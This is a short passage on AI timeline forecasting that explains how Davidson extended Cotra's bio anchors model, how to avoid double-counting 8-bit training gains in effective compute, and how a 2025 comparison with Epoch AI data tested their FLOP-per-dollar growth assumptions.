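In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model by letting AI speed up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Both models can be described in terms of effective compute, which is the number of physical operations in a training run multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Each improvement should be counted in only one factor. The gain from switching to 8-bit training appears as higher utilization if the price of computation is based on the 16-bit peak, but it is already included in the price if that is based on the 8-bit peak. A forecaster who uses the 8-bit price and also treats 8-bit training as a better algorithm counts the gain twice.

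John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data in 2025, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* applies most of the comparison to Cotra as well. It finds that Davidson and Cotra both came close on the growth of FLOP per dollar. For Cotra, this agrees with Epoch AI's two FP32 trends, which amount to growth by factors of 1.26 and 1.40 a year. Her factor of 1.32 falls between them, and the tournament's factor of 1.18 is below both.

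Crox's comparison tests growth rates, so it can't detect an error in the starting level. Cotra's 2020 and 2022 forecasts differ by a factor of 9.5 but apparently assume the same growth, so they would score the same.
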